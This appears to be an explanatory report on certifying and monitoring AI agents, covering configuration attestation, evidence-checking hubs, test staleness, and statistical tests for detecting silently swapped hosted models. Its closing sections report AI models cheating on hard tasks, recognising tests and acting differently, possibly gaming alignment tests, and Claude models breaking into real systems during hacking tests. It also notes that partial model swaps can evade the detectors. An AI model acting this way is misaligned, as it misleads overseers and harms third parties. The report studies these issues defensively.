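Zhou's certificate contains a fingerprint of the agent's full tool list, including each tool's version, code and permissions, to stop agents from gaining tools while their credentials stay valid. Whenever the agent requests access, the verifier recomputes the fingerprint and refuses if it differs. If the refund agent gained an email tool, its certificate would stop working until someone reauthorized it. The typo "300 days" wouldn't invalidate the certificate, because the certificate doesn't cover the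 prompt.

Zhou tested the system on a research assistant made of five agents that called Claude models. In 90 normal runs with 630 tool calls, the system raised no false alarms and added about 10 milliseconds to runs of about a minute. It also detected all seven staged attacks, which included an added tool, altered tool code and a substituted model. OAuth, a common standard for granting access, detected none. Zhou had designed the system to detect these kinds of attacks, so the result mainly shows that it works as intended.

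The certificate is weaker for closed-source tools, because the fingerprint covers only the tool's public description. A supplier can change the tool's code without changing that description. A tool that runs arbitrary code is also a problem, because listing it doesn't limit what the agent can do with it.

A dishonest host could also name one model and run another. To detect this, Zhou proposes replaying recorded requests on the declared model and comparing the text. This requires a model that gives similar answers when it receives the same request again. Zhou measured how closely nine models from seven providers reproduced their own answers with deliberate randomness turned off, on a scale where 1 means identical text. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 and Kimi K2.5 only 0.169, while comparisons between different providers' models averaged 0.114. Even with the best measure and threshold, the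 false-alarm rate and the miss rate for a single comparison add up to 41%. A verifier therefore needs many comparisons, especially for models like Kimi K2.5. Even a perfect match would show only that the declared model made the decision, not that the decision was right.

Some vendors won't want to reveal their tools to a stranger. Zhou describes a form of signature that lets an agent prove selected facts about its certificate and hide the rest. Checking it takes about 14 milliseconds instead of 0.1, which is still very little compared with the time a model call takes.

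### Checking the model, tools and prompt

Under *ATI*, an organization writes its agent's approved configuration into the agent's identity token. Each request to another organization then carries a signed report of what the agent is running now, and the receiver compares the two.

The researchers tested a simpler version on simulated university offices, such as admissions and financial aid. They ran 14 attacks on five older or smaller models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Most attacks had 75 trials, with each of five wordings tried three times on each model. A panel of language models judged the outcomes. With all its defenses on, *ATI* stopped 84% of attacks, up from 43%. Those totals include some values the researchers inferred rather than measured. For the 11 attacks they measured throughout, the rate rose from 40% to 80%.

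The configuration check had these effects:

| Attack | Stopped without the check | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone alters the prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Someone replaces a tool | 81% | 100% |
| Hidden instructions arrive in the data | 52% | 52% |

The model swap is the most informative case because the replacement, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did the job and nothing in its behavior revealed the swap. The check missed hidden instructions because they don't change the configuration. Agents completed 92% of normal tasks with the defenses and 91% without them, and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request.

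The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that compares two different fingerprints will always find a difference. In the simulation, the check also ran in the same process as the agent, and each organization checked its own agents. The researchers released the cross-organization version as a separate package and report no attack tests of it. That version relies on the caller's host to report honestly, so it doesn't give a stranger the protection they need from a dishonest host. Hardware that measures the software independently would help, but *ATI* doesn't include it.

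### Signing a test result

Xu and colleagues come closer to a capability attestation. In their design, an issuer runs a benchmark suited to the agent's declared field and signs the score. Their sample credential gives an agent 0.785 on AgentBench and links to the full report. That score is the average of the agent's results for planning (0.82), using a shopping site (0.75), operating a computer (0.68) and lateral thinking (0.89). A shop looking for a refund agent would care most about the shopping score, but that doesn't test refund policy. The sample also omits the number of trials, so a reader can't calculate a lower bound without opening the report.

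A credential can't show whether the agent works today, so Xu and colleagues add a "readiness probe". The agent must summarize a new piece of text, look up the date with one tool and compute the text's fingerprint with another. The reader can check the fingerprint exactly, and a language model judges the rest. The probe is a good deep check of the path from instructions to tools, but an agent could pass it and still misread the refund policy.

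The researchers measured speed and cost but didn't test whether agents with higher scores do better work. The whole exchange took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents or 50 pairs ran it at once, and registering an identity on a blockchain cost an estimated $0.88. The security proof assumes issuers act correctly, so it doesn't cover an issuer that inflates scores.

Goenka and colleagues ask for one example task. The agent's creator chooses the pass criteria from a shared library, and the agent does the task in a trusted execution environment, hardware that isolates a program and can prove what code it ran. If enough verifiers agree that the output meets the criteria, the agent gets "Verified" status.

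The hardware makes it hard to fake the run, but one run is very little evidence of how reliable the agent is, because an agent that fails half the time still has a 50% chance of passing. By the formula for clean trials, a single success supports only the claim that the agent succeeds more than 5% of the time. Goenka and colleagues report no experiments and leave attacks such as fake capability claims to future work.

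### Certifying the action instead of the agent

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes leaving the agent uncertified. It argues that hospitals and courts govern doctors and judges by requiring independent evidence before a consequential act, not by monitoring how they think. For example, a prescription for a controlled drug requires a patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid license, each from a separate source.

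An AI agent would work under the same rule. It could plan however it liked, but it would have no power to carry out high-risk actions itself. For a refund, the process might go like this:

1. The agent tells a control program, the hub, that it wants to refund a $40 kettle. The hub issues a random reference number and lists the evidence it needs.
2. The agent collects signed statements from the systems that hold the facts. The delivery system confirms that the kettle arrived 6 days ago, the payments database confirms that nobody has refunded it, and the login system confirms the customer's identity. Each statement includes the reference number and an expiry time.
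3. The hub checks the signatures, reference numbers and expiry times, and rejects the request if anything is missing.
4. The hub applies a fixed rule, such as "30 days or less, $100 or less, not already refunded". If the facts satisfy it, the hub makes the payment. Otherwise it refuses.
5. The hub records the decision and the evidence in a log that outsiders can check.

The agent can't forge the statements because it doesn't have the signing keys. If its prompt contains "300 days", the hub still blocks payment for a kettle that arrived 45 days ago. It also does so if someone swaps the model, or if all ten copies of the agent misread the policy in the same way. The shop doesn't need 299 clean trials to enforce the 30-day rule, or a new test of that rule when the model changes. Monitoring the agent's tool calls can't replace this check, because a payment request can look normal even when the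 delivery date makes it wrong.

Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges several limits. A signed statement can be false if its source is wrong or compromised. The hub's rule can also be wrong, and the typo does as much damage there as in the prompt. Facts can change between the check and the action. If the agent submits two refund requests for the same kettle within a second, the payments database may confirm for both that it hasn't been refunded, so the payment system still has to reject duplicates. Gathering the evidence takes time and engineering work, and the paper offers a proof of concept without measurements.

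The method also works only for facts that some system has recorded, so it can't check whether the kettle was broken. The hub has nothing to check if the agent wrongly tells a customer that the refund period has ended, because the agent never requests a payment. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 requests a day and gets 30 wrong. If 18 of those errors are payments that break a recorded rule, the hub stops all 18. It doesn't stop the other 12, which include wrong refusals and payments for undamaged goods.

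The shop should probably build the hub first, because it prevents errors that would otherwise only be tallied in a certificate. The certificate can then mainly cover the agent's judgment. The hub would help much less with an agent that drafts contracts, since that job is almost entirely judgment.

### Who vouches

A capability certificate is trustworthy only to the extent that its signer has reason to be careful. Xu and colleagues have each reader keep a list of trusted issuers, but this doesn't settle which issuers belong on it.

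An agent's report on itself is easy to produce and always current, but the agent's owner can make it report anything, and nobody can sue an agent. A shop can use such a report to learn whether the agent is busy, but should not treat it as evidence of skill.

An agent's developer knows the most about it, including which tests it failed, and gains the most from leaving those failures out of an attestation. A contract can give the developer a reason to promise only what its tests support. Suppose it promises that the agent will decide at most 5% of requests wrongly, and agrees to pay $40 for each error above that. If the true rate is 6%, a shop with 30,000 requests a month has 300 extra errors, and the developer owes it $12,000. For this to work, the shop needs a way to count the errors, and the developer needs enough money to pay.

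A paid outside firm can bring skill and a private set of test cases. But if the vendor chooses and pays the firm, a lenient firm will get more repeat business. Credit rating agencies had the same conflict when they gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later failed. The conflict is smaller if the shop pays, or if someone else assigns testers at random and rechecks some of their work. The shop may also have no contract with the tester, or one that limits damages to the test fee.

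Goenka and colleagues combine random selection with a deposit that verifiers can lose for dishonesty. The deposit has to be large enough to outweigh a bribe. If a verifier puts up $1,000 and has a 10% chance of losing it for a false report, the expected loss is $100, so any larger bribe is worth taking. A deposit also doesn't fix a weak test that every verifier grades honestly. And since TessIndex lets creators issue tradable tokens linked to their agents, a creator might profit from "Verified" status even without customers.

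An independent body, such as a public agency or standards institute, earns nothing from the sale, so it has less reason to please the vendor. It is also likely to be slower, may be hard to sue, and won't write a test for one shop's refund policy. It would probably do more good by accrediting testers and rechecking a sample of their certificates than by testing agents itself.

The shop may be the best tester of the refund agent because it has the past requests, knows the policy and bears the losses. A shop without the staff to run the tests could hire a firm directly.

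### A certificate for the refund agent

A minimal honest certificate would fit on one page. The figures here are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Version 12; fingerprints of the harness, prompt and tool list; model name and version as the provider reports them; permission to pay up to $100 |
| Task class | Refund requests in English for single-item orders of up to $100, under the shop's 30-day policy |
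| Trials | 500 requests drawn at random from those the shop received in October 2026, with one run each; 3 reruns after sandbox crashes; no earlier rounds for this version |
| Result | 485 correct, 6 wrong payments, 9 wrong refusals |
| Lower bound | More than 95% correct, with 95% confidence |
| Conditions | A sandbox copy of the shop's systems; two employees set the correct results before the test; a program graded the payments and a person graded the replies |
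| Not tested | Larger orders, other languages, organized fraud, the live payment connection |
| Tester | Name of the firm; paid by the shop; liable for up to a stated amount; tested on November 20, 2026 |

The tester signs the whole page, so a vendor can't quote the 97% success rate and drop the list of untested cases.

The certificate separates wrong payments from wrong refusals because they cost the shop different amounts. Six wrong payments in 500 trials are consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.4%, at the same confidence. At 1,000 requests a day and $40 each, that rate would mean up to about $960 a day in wrong payments. The shop can compare this figure with the cost of using people instead, which it couldn't do with an overall score of 0.785.

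The test result and remote attestation depend on each other. The tester's signature covers how version 12 performed in November, and the attestation exchange before each payment shows that version 12 is still running. Without that exchange, a vendor could take the test with an expensive model and then serve customers with a cheap one.

A signed attestation doesn't cover the model itself if the vendor rents it from an AI laboratory. The vendor's server can record the name of the model it calls, but it can't take a fingerprint of software on the laboratory's machines. When bugs in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's responses worse in August 2025, a customer's prompt, tools and model name could all have stayed the same, and in that case every fingerprint in the attestation would still have matched.

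## How long a test result stays valid

A certificate dated November 20 describes how the refund agent performed around that date, and it may not describe how the agent performs later. Server operators rarely have this problem because their probes produce a new result every few seconds, but a capability test costs far too much to repeat that often.

### The price of constant testing

Suppose one trial of the refund agent costs 50 cents in model use. The 299 clean trials that support a claim of 99% then cost about $150. Repeating the test every ten seconds, the default interval for a Kubernetes probe, would take 8,640 runs and cost about $1.3 million a day.

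Much smaller tests can also be too expensive to keep running. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes DailyBench, a project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $150 test would cost about $11.50 in a year and less than a dollar in two. Constant testing would still cost about $99,000 a day after the first year. The decline in price slows from 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a performance level to 4.7-fold a year two years later. It also differs by benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year for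 one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold for another.

The shop can't get much of this saving without changing its agent. In one of Roodman and Bye's examples, the price of achieving a given score on a science exam fell 725-fold in under 18 months, but the lower price came from using a newer model. If the shop switches to a cheaper model, it needs a new certificate.

Even with cheaper models, someone has to decide the correct result for each new case. If that takes an employee three minutes each, 299 cases take about 15 hours. At $20 an hour, that is $300, twice the cost of running the agent.

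### What makes a result stale

Age alone does no harm. If nobody changes the agent, and the shop's customers and policy stay the same, a test result is as good after a year as after a day. Several things can make it out of date:

- The model provider replaces the tested version, or redirects its name to another model.
- Someone changes the prompt, a tool, a permission or the harness.
- The vendor moves to a different hosting company. Many companies run the same open model, but with different software, hardware and settings.
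- Customers send a different mix of requests. After Christmas, for example, the shop may get many more returns of several items at once.
- The shop changes its policy. If it shortens the refund period to 14 days, some of the "correct" answers in the old test become wrong.

A change in the mix of requests is easy to miss because the agent stays the same, so every fingerprint still matches. The certificate's success rate for each class of task may still hold, but its overall rate no longer does, because that rate depends on the mix.

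An expiry date is a rough allowance for changes that the relying party can't see. Suppose something about the agent changes every two weeks, and each change has a 5% chance of breaking its ability to handle refunds. If nobody tests or repairs the agent, the chance that the ability has survived n changes is 0.95ⁿ:

| Time since the test | Changes | Chance that the ability is intact |
|---|---|---|
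| 4 weeks | 2 | 90% |
| 12 weeks | 6 | 74% |
| 26 weeks | 13 | 51% |
| 52 weeks | 26 | 26% |

After half a year, confidence that the agent still works is only slightly above 50%. These figures are slightly too high because they assume the agent certainly worked on the day of the test. They also depend heavily on the assumed 5% chance of breakage per change. With a 1% chance, confidence after 26 weeks would be 88%, and with a 10% chance it would be 25%. The 30-day validity period in Mittal's proposal for agent descriptions would suit the 5% case if the relying party accepts 90% confidence.

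### Re-testing on change, with small tests in between

A better rule is that the certificate covers one configuration and expires when that configuration changes. The shop then re-tests after each change instead of on a fixed date. Repeating the 500 trials in its certificate costs $250, or $6,500 a year if the configuration changes every two weeks. Combining changes into one release a month would halve the cost, but if the new version failed, the shop would have to work out which change was responsible.

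The shop also needs protection against changes it doesn't know about. A sentinel test is a small set of tasks that an operator runs often to find out when a full test is needed. The shop might run 30 refund requests through the sandbox each day, at a cost of $15, and investigate if the agent gets four or more wrong.

An agent that is still right 97% of the time would cause a false alarm on about 1.2% of days, or four times a year. If its success rate fell to 80%, the test would catch the drop on the first day 88% of the time. But if the rate fell only to 94%, which doubles the number of mistakes, the alarm would sound on 10% of days. The shop has to pool a week or more of results to find a drop that small.

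The best sentinel tasks are ones the agent almost always gets right, because each failure is then informative. The shop should also regularly replace some of them with recent requests. Otherwise the test will keep measuring the agent on last year's mix of customers.

Daily sentinel runs cost about $5,500 a year, bringing the total for the program to about $12,000. Running the full 500-trial test every day would cost about $91,000.

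### Service level objectives and error budgets

Sentinel tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include. To catch other failures, the shop has to check what the agent does with real customers and decide in advance how many mistakes it will accept.

Reliability engineers set targets called service level objectives (SLOs). An SLO specifies a level of quality and the period over which to measure it. The failures it allows are its error budget.

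The shop might set an objective of 96% over 28 days for the refund agent, which scored 97% in its test. With 1,000 requests a day, the budget is 4% of 28,000, or 1,120 wrong decisions. The shop can't grade every decision, so its staff check a random 50 a day, which takes two and a half hours at three minutes each. Over 28 days they check 1,400 decisions, so the budget for that sample is 56 mistakes.

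An agent that is right 97% of the time would average 42 mistakes in the sample and exceed the budget of 56 only about 1% of the time. One that is right 94% of the time would average 84 and almost always exceed it. If a change raised the error rate from 3% to 12%, staff would find about six mistakes a day instead of one or two, and the 28-day total would pass 56 on about the fourth day. By then the agent would have made nearly 500 wrong decisions, so checking a sample would limit the damage but not prevent it.

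The certificate can state that it becomes invalid when the budget runs out. This works only if the relying party checks the certificate's status before relying on it, as the shop's payment system could do before each refund. The shop should count only mistakes on requests within the certificate's scope. If customers start writing in Spanish and the agent handles their requests badly, the shop has a problem, but the certificate for English requests may still be accurate.

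### Comparing a model's answers with a reference

The shop can re-test after a change only if it learns about it. Signed version checks cover the harness, prompt and tools, but not a model that the vendor rents through an API. For such models, researchers have developed tests that check for changes in the answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, provided the starting point for much of this work. An auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, or to the same API at two different times. The auditor then measures whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. The main version of the test uses the statistic:

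D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are two reference answers to a prompt, b and b′ are two of the API's answers to it, E is the average, and k is the number of positions at which two answers contain the same token. Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, as do two API answers, but a reference answer and an API answer agree at only 9. Then D is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sets came from the same model with the same settings, D would be close to zero. The auditor can estimate how large D gets by chance by shuffling the answers between the two sets many times and recalculating D each time.

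Gao and colleagues collected an average of 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, or 250 answers from each source. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected a median of 77.4% of altered models. The alterations included quantization, which compresses the model's numbers to lower precision, and adding a hidden watermark to the text. The test was much less likely to detect a mild reduction in precision that most providers consider acceptable.

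The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. The distribution of answers from 11 endpoints differed from that of Meta's published models. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as an entirely different model would. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and reports that the company didn't see the results before publication.

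The test works less well if a provider swaps the model for only some requests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from a quantized copy. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test detected the substitution no more often than it raised false alarms. Comparing answers word for word doesn't solve the problem, because even with randomness turned off, answers from commercial APIs never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models across 100 prompts.

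### Honest differences between hosts

A host can run the right model and still produce unusual answers if it sets its own temperature (which controls randomness), adds a system prompt or discourages repetition. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test designed to be unaffected by these choices. The test needs a local copy of the advertised model, so it works only for models with public weights. The same restriction applies to the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025).

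The auditor first uses the local copy to measure how surprising each API answer is:

z = Σ(s − H) / √V

For each token, s is its surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability the local model gives it), and H is the expected surprisal at that point under the local model. V is the expected variance of the whole sum. An answer with a z of 3 is three standard deviations more surprising than the model's typical text.

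The auditor next adjusts one temperature setting so that the scores for the whole batch center on zero. An honest host's settings shift nearly all the answers together, so this step removes most of their effect. Individual answers from a substitute model still tend to be surprising after the adjustment. The auditor counts the answers with a z above 3 and flags the host if there are more than honest configurations would produce.

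Each test uses 200 requests, costs less than 16 cents in API charges, and takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. Across 26 endpoints that appeared honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. In the same paper's short-answer comparison, a version of Gao and colleagues' test adjusted to tolerate honest differences detected none of the 10% substitutions.

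*API-TAIL* also reports that the test never detected a 10% substitution, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was the previous Qwen model, served from its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. A vendor could therefore save money this way with little risk that the test would detect it.

Some legitimate changes may still matter to the shop. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) evaluates a test that uses 80 answers. The test flagged 78% of complete model swaps, only 8% of small temperature changes, and 61% of cases where the same model switched between its lowest and highest reasoning effort. The paper treats a change in effort as legitimate, so these last cases count as unwanted alarms. But users of Claude Code noticed when Anthropic lowered the default effort, so a shop might want to be alerted to such a change.

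### Tracking one token at a time

An operator who wants hourly monitoring needs something cheaper than hundreds of requests per test. Some APIs report the probabilities the model gave to its most likely next tokens, usually as logarithms. Chauvin and colleagues send a prompt consisting of the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record these log probabilities. The values vary slightly from one request to the next, so the test compares averages:

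S = (1/m) Σ |ā₁ − ā₂|

The test compares each token's average log probability in two sets of replies. With ten replies in each set, it could often detect that a model had changed after a single step of further training. If an auditor picks one altered model and one unaltered model at random, the test gives the altered one the higher score about 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a 100-question algebra test and 67.0% for Gao and colleagues' method. Sampling a model once an hour costs about 14 cents a year at the prices of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model.

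The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months, observing each one for part of that time. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Their threshold was very strict, so they probably missed smaller changes. No provider confirmed any of the 37. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

At that rate, a hosted model changes about once every 14 months, compared with every two weeks in the example above. Most changes to a refund agent would probably come from people editing its prompt and tools, and the vendor can record those edits.

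*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using only the text it returns. The method doesn't use log probabilities because only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned them. Instead, it looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost equally likely. Even with the temperature set to zero, the model may answer such a prompt with "A" about half the time and "B" the other half, because of rounding errors and differences in how the server groups requests. A tiny change to the model can break the tie and make it answer "A" every time.

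The statistic is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each token's share. For a change from an even split to all "A", it is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5. A single prompt can mislead because an unchanged, evenly split model gives three matching answers a quarter of the time. With five such prompts, this happens on all five in only about one test in a thousand.

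The standard test sends each of five prompts three times and compares the answers with 50 earlier ones for each prompt. It ranked an altered model above an unaltered one about 90% of the time, and hourly tests cost $2.20 a year. On 53 commercial endpoints, the researchers found eight lasting changes in 23 days. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer one with 14 billion. The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study, although the two studies covered different endpoints.

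Monitoring more of each answer takes more resources but can help show how hosts differ. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that samples 800 short answers every few hours, converts them to lists of numbers that represent their content, and compares them with a baseline. The system accumulates evidence across rounds, so a small change can eventually trigger an alarm. In controlled tests with hourly rounds, it detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and quantization in the first round after each change. It needed 18 rounds, or 14,400 requests, to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

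In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues compared companies that hosted the same Kimi K2 model. DeepInfra's answers shifted in almost every round, while those from Moonshot AI, the model's developer, stayed stable. When the monitor flagged a change at another host, Parasail, the company confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved the model to a different hardware provider.

The shop may not be able to run any of these tests itself. It sees the refund agent's replies to customers, which have passed through the vendor's prompt and harness, and it can't send a bare "x" directly to the model. To do that, it would need the vendor's cooperation or a separate account with the same model provider, and a separate account might not reach the same servers.

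### Moonshot's checks of other hosts

Moonshot publishes its Kimi models for other companies to host. Users who get poor results from a badly configured host may blame the model, so Moonshot has its own reason to check those hosts. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot reports that many odd benchmark scores came from hosts or users choosing the wrong randomness settings. It began enforcing the right settings on its own API, but then found widespread differences between its results and those of other hosts.

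Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests one ability that agents need, calling tools. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version for another testing system, replays a fixed set of conversations on a host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's official API. The first measure is whether the host's copy calls a tool on the same prompts. The usual score for this is F1:

F1 = 2 × (calls in common) / (official calls + host's calls)

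If the official API calls a tool on 100 prompts and the host's copy calls one on 90, and 80 prompts are in both sets, F1 is 160/190, or 84%. The second measure is the share of calls that have the fields and data types the tool requires.

A format check can't detect when a host calls tools less often than the official model. In results from 15 November 2025, all 1,703 tool calls from the host Fireworks had the right format, but this was about 13% fewer than the 1,958 calls from Moonshot's official API. Moonshot's faster official service made 1,984. We can't tell from the count alone whether the missing calls were needed. We can't tell from F1 either, because it measures agreement with Moonshot's API. If the official model calls a tool when it shouldn't, a host that does the same gets credit for the mistake.

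Test results can differ for mundane reasons. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to match Moonshot's Kimi K2 results using the vLLM model server. Its main advice is to use copies of the model with an updated chat template, the file that arranges messages and tool descriptions into the text the model reads.

Moonshot's newer verifier first checks that the host enforces the right settings, then runs five tests covering image reading, varied visual questions, long mathematical answers, tool calls and software repair. The image-reading test is a quick check that takes five minutes. The long answers can expose memory bugs and quantization damage that don't show up in short ones. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, a full run costs about $480, which is reasonable before a release but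 too much for an hourly check.

### A detected change may be harmless

Tests that only detect changes in a model's answers don't show whether the model has become worse at handling refunds. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on a set of programming tasks. Distance accounted for about 39% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.392). In some pairs, both models failed nearly every task but in different ways, so the distance was large and the difference in accuracy was small.

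Quantization can also change a model without much effect on its standard test scores. Cai and colleagues found that a large Llama model answered 78.2% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its quantized copy answered 77.8%. On a harder science test, the copy scored higher than the original, 33.2% against 29.6%. A host that quantizes a model without telling customers is still misleading them, but the shop's certificate might still be valid.

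A faulty system can also pass a test. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applies Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers of AI models, warns that a pass doesn't certify that a reseller is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled answers. A test of the model alone can't detect a fault in the harness, such as the bug that made Claude Code forget its earlier reasoning.

The shop therefore needs both kinds of test, and should respond to the combination:

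| | Refund test passes | Refund test fails |
|---|---|---|
| **No change detected in the model** | Keep the certificate | Revoke it, and look at the tools, the harness and the mix of requests |
| **Change detected in the model** | Issue a new certificate for the new configuration | Revoke it, and return to the earlier model if the provider still offers it |

When a change detector raises an alarm, the shop should normally run a full refund test before revoking anything. If 5% of changes break the agent's ability, as in the earlier example, automatic revocation would stop a working agent 19 times for every time it stopped a broken one. Each re-test costs $250, and the shop can lower the agent's spending limit while the test runs.

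## Agents that behave differently when tested

A refund test shows how the agent treats the tester, and the shop has to assume that it treats customers the same way. Ordinary services sometimes break this assumption by accident, when the code that answers health checks works but customers' requests fail. Sending the check along the same path as a real request helps with a web server, but it helps less with an agent, because a language model reads the whole request and any detail that suggests a test can change how the agent behaves.

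### Byzantine faults

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes components that give different answers to different observers. It uses the example of generals camped around a city who must agree by messenger whether to attack, although some are traitors. Engineers now call a fault Byzantine when a component may send conflicting information, whether because of an attacker or a bad circuit.

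Three generals, a commander and two lieutenants, can't be sure of agreeing if one of them is a traitor. If the commander orders one lieutenant to attack and the second lieutenant reports an order to retreat, the first can't tell whether the commander sent two different orders or the second lieutenant is lying. With a third lieutenant, the three can compare their orders and follow the majority. To be sure of agreeing despite m traitors, the army needs at least 3m + 1 generals. Signed orders lower that number, because a traitor can't misreport what the commander wrote.

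The formula helps only if few components fail at once. Copies of one model share most of their mistakes, so a vote among them misses many errors.

Voting among copies of a model doesn't help if the model recognizes a test, because all the copies see the same signs, behave well and agree. The tester has to vary the request instead, for example by sending the same refund case once written as a test and once as an ordinary customer's message, and comparing what the agent does.

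### Training on material like the test

An agent may pass a test because its developer trained or tuned it on the same cases, which researchers call contamination. This can happen by accident, since public test questions often end up in training data.

New cases of equal difficulty can expose an agent that does better on published test cases than on unfamiliar ones. If a refund agent gets 98% of 500 published cases right but only 90% of 200 new ones, the gap is about 3.6 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

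Contamination is harder to detect in tests of good behavior. Training that penalizes deception in test-like situations may make a model more honest everywhere, or only in such situations. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that it is hard to tell whether AI companies' training simply taught models to game the tests of alignment (how well a model's behavior matches what its developers intend). Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 argued that there was little significant contamination in that model's case.

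Cheating during the test also inflates scores. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, describes its pilot study of risks from agents inside four AI companies in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), an outside summary of the study, 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating. At that rate, an agent that scored 50% would score 42% if the successes that involved cheating were not counted.

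### Test conditions that differ from use

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' real systems during tests of their hacking ability. The instructions said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

These cases suggest that an agent can behave worse in a test than in use, because it may see less reason to be careful if it believes it is in a simulation. People usually worry about the opposite. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its released models, so the tests are weak evidence of how often customers would see such behavior.

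Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. People disagree about how much that excuses the models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats a criticism from Nathan Calvin, who scrutinizes AI companies, that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later walked the letter back. The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they continued if they noticed evidence that the systems might be real.

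The refund agent's sandbox may differ from real use in more mundane ways. Its order records may be tidy, its customers may always know their order numbers, and its payment system may never respond slowly. The agent's score there can be too high even if it has never seen the test cases and has not detected that it is being tested.

### Recognizing a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model may write in its reasoning that it suspects a test, or the suspicion may be detectable only in its internal activity. Anthropic has chosen case studies in which the model did not mention being evaluated, but cautions that this is far from enough to establish whether the model suspected a test.

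Anthropic now measures the internal signs as well. In its audits of new models, an AI investigator with tools for reading internal activity reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects the published rates:

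| Model | Transcripts scored 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The notes *Evaluation Awareness* give an older figure of about 29% for Claude Mythos Preview. That figure counts transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test, whether or not this affected a choice, so it isn't comparable.

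cheema objects that Anthropic reports how often awareness affects a choice but gives little or no estimate of how the behavior changes, in either size or direction. A model that suspects a test might refuse a harmful request it would otherwise have carried out, or it might play along with one it would otherwise have refused. The two call for opposite corrections to the test result.

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of ordinary cases but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 43% of the test cases, the test will show a violation rate of 0.57%, which is too low but still useful. A tester could also count only the cases without signs of recognition. If all 299 trials in a test were clean, they would support a claim that violations occur in fewer than 1% of cases, but only about 170 would count, and those would support a claim of fewer than 1.7%. The tester would need about 525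 trials to support the 1% claim.

This correction assumes that the model recognizes tests at the same rate in every case, which is probably false. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Mythos Preview clearly expressed suspicion mainly in the most extreme scenarios, such as one in which it was told that a misaligned AI had stolen it, and in scenarios designed to indicate testing. If a model recognizes nearly every test of a dangerous action but few tests of routine work, its average recognition rate can be moderate even though its results on the dangerous actions are almost worthless.

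### What passes and failures prove

A test can measure whether an agent is able to do something or whether it will refrain from doing something. The same result carries different weight as evidence in each case.

| Question | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent do the task? | It could do it then, under those conditions | It may lack the ability, or the tester may have used a poor prompt, a low effort setting or a broken tool |
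| Will the agent refrain from a forbidden action? | It refrained in the cases tried | It will take that action in at least one situation |

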